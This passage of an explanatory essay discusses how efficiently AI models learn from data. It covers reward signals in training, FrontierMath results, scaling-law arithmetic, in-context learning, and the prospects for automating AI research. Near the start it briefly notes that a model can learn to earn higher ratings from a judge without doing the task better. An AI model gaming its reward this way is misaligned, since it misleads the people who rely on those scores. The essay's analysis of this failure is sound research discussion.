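- a model trained on human judgments to predict how people would rate a response;
- a language model that marks responses against written criteria;
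- the model's own confidence, or the agreement among its attempts;
- the effects of an action in a simulated or real environment.

All but the last of these are opinions about quality, and a model in training can learn to get higher ratings from the judge without doing the task better. Even in mathematics, a model's attempts can agree on a wrong answer. R-Zero uses the model's most common answer as the answer key, and Liu, Jin and colleagues note that the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% during training. The model's scores began to drop after three or four rounds.

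Wang and colleagues' experiments with wrong answer keys suggest that training can tolerate scattered marking mistakes but is harmed by consistently rewarding a plausible wrong answer. When they randomly changed 60% of the answers in the set of 1,209 problems, the model still reached 71.8% on MATH500, compared with 73.6% with the correct key. They also changed the answer to the sail problem. When the new answer was an absurd number that the model never produced, it reached 64.4%, about what it could gain with no useful marks. When the new answer was 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, it learned to give that answer and reached only 57.0%. A language model used as a judge is likely to reward plausible mistakes consistently, because it has regular preferences and may share the student model's misconceptions.

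### The frontier mathematics scores

The largest gains from this period have come in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned, mostly from professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each contributor did a short research project and turned it into a question whose answer a program can check. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, henry (2026) reported that the best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

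The two scores are for different versions of the problem set, because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7 after an audit in June 2026. These changes cannot explain a rise of this size. Astra also solved the one remaining problem that no model had solved before. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

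Epoch AI now has a harder test with no answer key. It consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026 according to Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved 2 of the 68. This check is closer to the rules of Go, since it can confirm a proof that no person has found before.

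These scores show that a shortage of text had not stopped models from improving at mathematics by late 2026. Developers may not have reached the data wall by then, so the scores are not evidence that they had got past it. Epoch AI's forecast for when developers would use up public text ranged from 2026 to 2032.

We also can't tell from the scores how much human data Astra used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. A model could reach 97.6% by getting more from the same text, by practicing on millions of generated problems, or by training on new problems and solutions that the developer paid experts to write. In the last case, the model would be learning from additional human data rather than getting more from existing data.

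## How far models still are from human learners

In small experiments, slow-reading methods made a given amount of human text as useful as roughly 1.5 to 10 times that amount. The gap between models and people looks far larger than that. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. He saw little sign that they had become better at learning from it.

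### Practice as a source of data

Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way to produce training data. The model's successful attempts become text that it learns to predict, much as it learned to predict web text. Since a model learns nothing from a task it always fails, developers first pay people to demonstrate the skill.

Patel's evidence is the job listings at Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply training data. The companies seek specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to write market research. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, marking criteria and explanations of their reasoning. He gives no source for that number, which is probably much lower for skills whose answers are easy to check.

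In practice, a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, Patel writes, while GRPO has a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. The number of attempts per problem in Wang and colleagues' run on 1,209 problems falls within that range.

Patel also cites how quickly rivals catch up as evidence that data drives progress. Epoch AI found that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months, and a rival can train on a leading model's answers but can't learn its developer's training tricks from them. Patel's conclusion doesn't follow, because even if a better learning method had produced the leading model's skills, a rival could still copy those skills from its answers without knowing the method.

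Two other sources offer better support. Tom Reed, in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), cites two analysts who attribute most of the growth in what models can do with a given amount of computing to better data rather than better algorithms. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts much faster progress than Reed does, but also calls it plausible that better data explains a large part of these gains.

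### Counting the words

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years, at 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million. He says leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, "close to a million fold" more.

| Training text | Multiple of 200 million words |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 |
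| 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3) | 75,000 |
| 100 trillion tokens | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion tokens | 1,000,000 |

His figure therefore holds only at the top of his range. He also counts each word as one token. At three quarters of a word per token, 200 million words are about 270 million tokens. This lowers every multiple by a quarter, but the smallest is still about 37,500.

The comparison counts only the words each learner takes in. Leading models know more law, chemistry and foreign languages than any 18-year-old, so some of the extra text gives them extra knowledge. Patel uses "sample efficiency" for both this gap and the gap in practice attempts, but the word count concerns data efficiency.

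### Would a larger model need less text?

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is very large. Patel estimates that it has 100 trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells), while leading models have roughly 5 trillion weights. If a synapse does about the same job as a weight, perhaps a model 10 or 100 times larger could learn as efficiently as a person.

Patel's reply relies on an equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to over 400 training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

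L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the model's prediction error.
- E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text.
- N is the number of weights, and A/N^α is the additional error from having too few.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the additional error from having too little text.
- A, B, α and β are constants. The exponents α and β set how fast each error shrinks, and the paper gives them as 0.34 and 0.28.

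Start with a model that has the lowest loss possible for its computing budget. The cost of training is proportional to N × D, so at the best split, making the model 1% larger and the text 1% shorter leaves the loss unchanged. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the full derivation, which leads to this condition:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The error from limited size is therefore β/α, or 0.82, times the error from limited text. Now let the model grow without limit. The error from limited size disappears, and the error from limited text can rise by the same amount without changing the loss. If D′ is the smaller amount of text that the infinite model needs, then:

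B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) ≈ 8.5

An infinitely large model would need 8.5 times less text, which Patel rounds to 10. The constants A, B and E cancel out, so this ratio is the same at every scale.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, change the result only slightly. The same algebra also covers finite models:

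| Size of the model | Saving in text, original exponents | Saving in text, corrected exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 20 times larger (100 trillion weights) | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| 100 times larger | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
| Infinitely large | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

Models smaller than the compute-optimal size for their text have more to gain from growing. For the larger Llama 3, the limit rises to about 29 times with either pair of exponents, which is still far below 37,500.

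The equation may also be least reliable in the cases this argument depends on. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that its predictions are least accurate when model size and the amount of text are badly out of proportion. The paper proposed a version in which the two kinds of error interact. The formula for the saving stays the same, and the paper's exponents for two collections of training runs give limits of 2.7 and 7.7 times, so Patel's conclusion still holds.

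The two more important assumptions are that the training recipe stays the same and that loss measures learning. All the original runs used less than one pass over the text and much the same recipe, so the equation doesn't describe what a different recipe could do. The tenfold gain in the Slowrun contest, for example, came from changing the recipe as well as using far more weights. People are poor at predicting the next token even though they learn well, and a small fall in loss might bring a large improvement in some skill, including learning from a prompt. Patel has a good case that size alone won't close the gap, but he hasn't shown that it's impossible to close with gradient descent.

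### What people bring to the task

Another objection is that evolution trained people before they were born. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but it fits in 0.75, because each of its 3 billion letters is one of four and needs only two bits. The weights of leading models take up terabytes. Evolution more likely supplied a good way of learning and good goals for it, such as curiosity, and Patel thinks models lack both.

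People also see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that this sensory data would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, though other ways of counting give far more. He argues that people don't need all this data, since blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. Blindness is the better example, because vision supplies most of the sensory data. His claim that deaf people who sign take in much less language is doubtful, because a sign language is a full language. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues more carefully that deaf and blind people may do worse on language tasks but often reason normally about new problems.

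Childhood experience may explain more than evolution does about how quickly people learn new tasks. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues took a simple video game and disguised the things that people recognize at once, such as ladders, keys and spikes. Players needed over 20 minutes to finish the disguised version, compared with less than 2 for the original. Their speed on the original had come largely from what they already knew. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours starts with 16 years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do, so the teenager's task is different from that of a network that starts from random weights.

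People can also rehearse in their heads, and some programs do something similar. EfficientZero learns a model of a game and practices inside it. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a follow-up essay from the same summer, Patel writes that EfficientZero would probably beat a person at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours. But it simulates dozens of games for each step in the real one. If much of human efficiency comes from prior knowledge and rehearsal, developers might close most of the gap with methods they already know, by using far more computing per example. Simulating the world is much harder than simulating an Atari game, though, and nobody has built a general learner that could learn from a childhood's worth of video, games and books and then learn to drive in 20 hours.

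Patel has another answer to the argument from prior knowledge. Pretraining is a model's equivalent of childhood, yet a pretrained model still needs a great deal of data to learn each new skill. He writes that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language.

### Learning in the prompt

Like a student, a trained model may not need many examples to learn something new. It can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the documentation once in its prompt. This is close to a fair comparison with a student, because the model has already been trained. Forethought thinks in-context learning is already much more efficient and flexible than training from scratch.

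Patel accepts that models learn efficiently from what is in their prompt, but doubts that this can replace learning in the weights. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its prompt, while its weights, at 16 bits each, hold only 0.075 bits for each token of its training text. The prompt takes about 35 million times as much storage per token, so keeping months of job experience there would need an impractical amount of memory.

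When developers move the learning into the weights, they lose the efficiency. Patel's example is the model behind Cursor's autocomplete, which uses over 400 million requests a day to learn just which suggested edits users accept. The gap between models and people is therefore widest in what they can retain from a little experience, which is close to the weakness Aschenbrenner described in footnote 24. Patel sees promise in the kind of distillation that Procedural Memory Distillation uses.

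### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who left and started Safe Superintelligence, offered a different student analogy in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. One student practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. Another practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever asked which student would have the better career, and Patel chose the second.

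Sutskever agreed, and said models resemble the other student even more closely. Developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate variations and train models on them all. He thought this might explain why a model could do well on difficult tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

Aschenbrenner compares a model to a student who has skimmed the textbook and still needs to work some problems, whereas in Sutskever's comparison the model has already worked far more problems than any student and still carries less over to new situations. If Sutskever is right, more practice will produce more skills of the kind practiced, but it won't by itself produce a learner who needs only 100 hours of practice.

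Sutskever also doubted that evolution could explain the difference. Evolution might have prepared people for seeing and moving, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that, so he suspected that people have a better way of learning. Part of it may be an inner sense of how well things are going, which lets a learner driver correct a mistake without waiting for a grade at the end. He thought such a sense would make reinforcement learning faster, but considered poor generalization the deeper problem. He said he had ideas about the cause that he couldn't discuss.

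The two students illustrate his view but don't test it, and they describe the models of 2025. GPT-6 Astra's later results suggest that what models learn in training can carry over a long way within mathematics. Those results are weaker evidence about whether it carries over to running a company.

### Does it matter?

A model's inefficiency at learning may not matter much for common work. Patel points out that a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer wouldn't be worth training, because that person could do only one job at a time. But a developer can train a model once and use it billions of times. If a skill costs $100 million to train and people use it a billion times, the training adds ten cents to each use.

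Models have difficulty learning work that they can't practice at scale. Patel says a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point. Developers can copy a software project a thousand times, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practicing on its checkout, though developers can build imitation websites. Starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign may take months or years to produce a result, and nobody can replay the same situation. Patel concludes that models will need to learn efficiently from scarce experience to become good at such work.

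Reed thinks even that wouldn't be enough. He argues that for most jobs, the available text describes or comments on the work but doesn't record the steps, so training on it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. He concludes that even a more efficient learner would lack the data it needs, and that developers will have to get it by putting models to work in the real economy. This goes a little too far. Good trial lawyers learned from a limited number of cases, some instruction and a lot of reading. People can evidently learn the job from that much material, though current training methods can't, so a more efficient learner would have something to learn from.

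Forethought expects AI systems to solve the problem themselves by automating AI research and finding a learning method at least as efficient as a person's. The systems could then quickly collect the data they needed. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, the recordings would contain about 300 years of experience for each job.

Reed doubts that researchers shut in a data center could tell which learning method would work outside it. Forethought answers that learning methods transfer much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the method behind AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, produced networks that mastered each game. So researchers could develop a method on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones.

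This plan depends on today's models first becoming good enough at AI research, even though they need so much data to learn. They have an advantage in this field because developers can run many small experiments in parallel and measure the results. But Forethought warns that there is far less data on research judgment than on programming, which could delay the automation of AI research.
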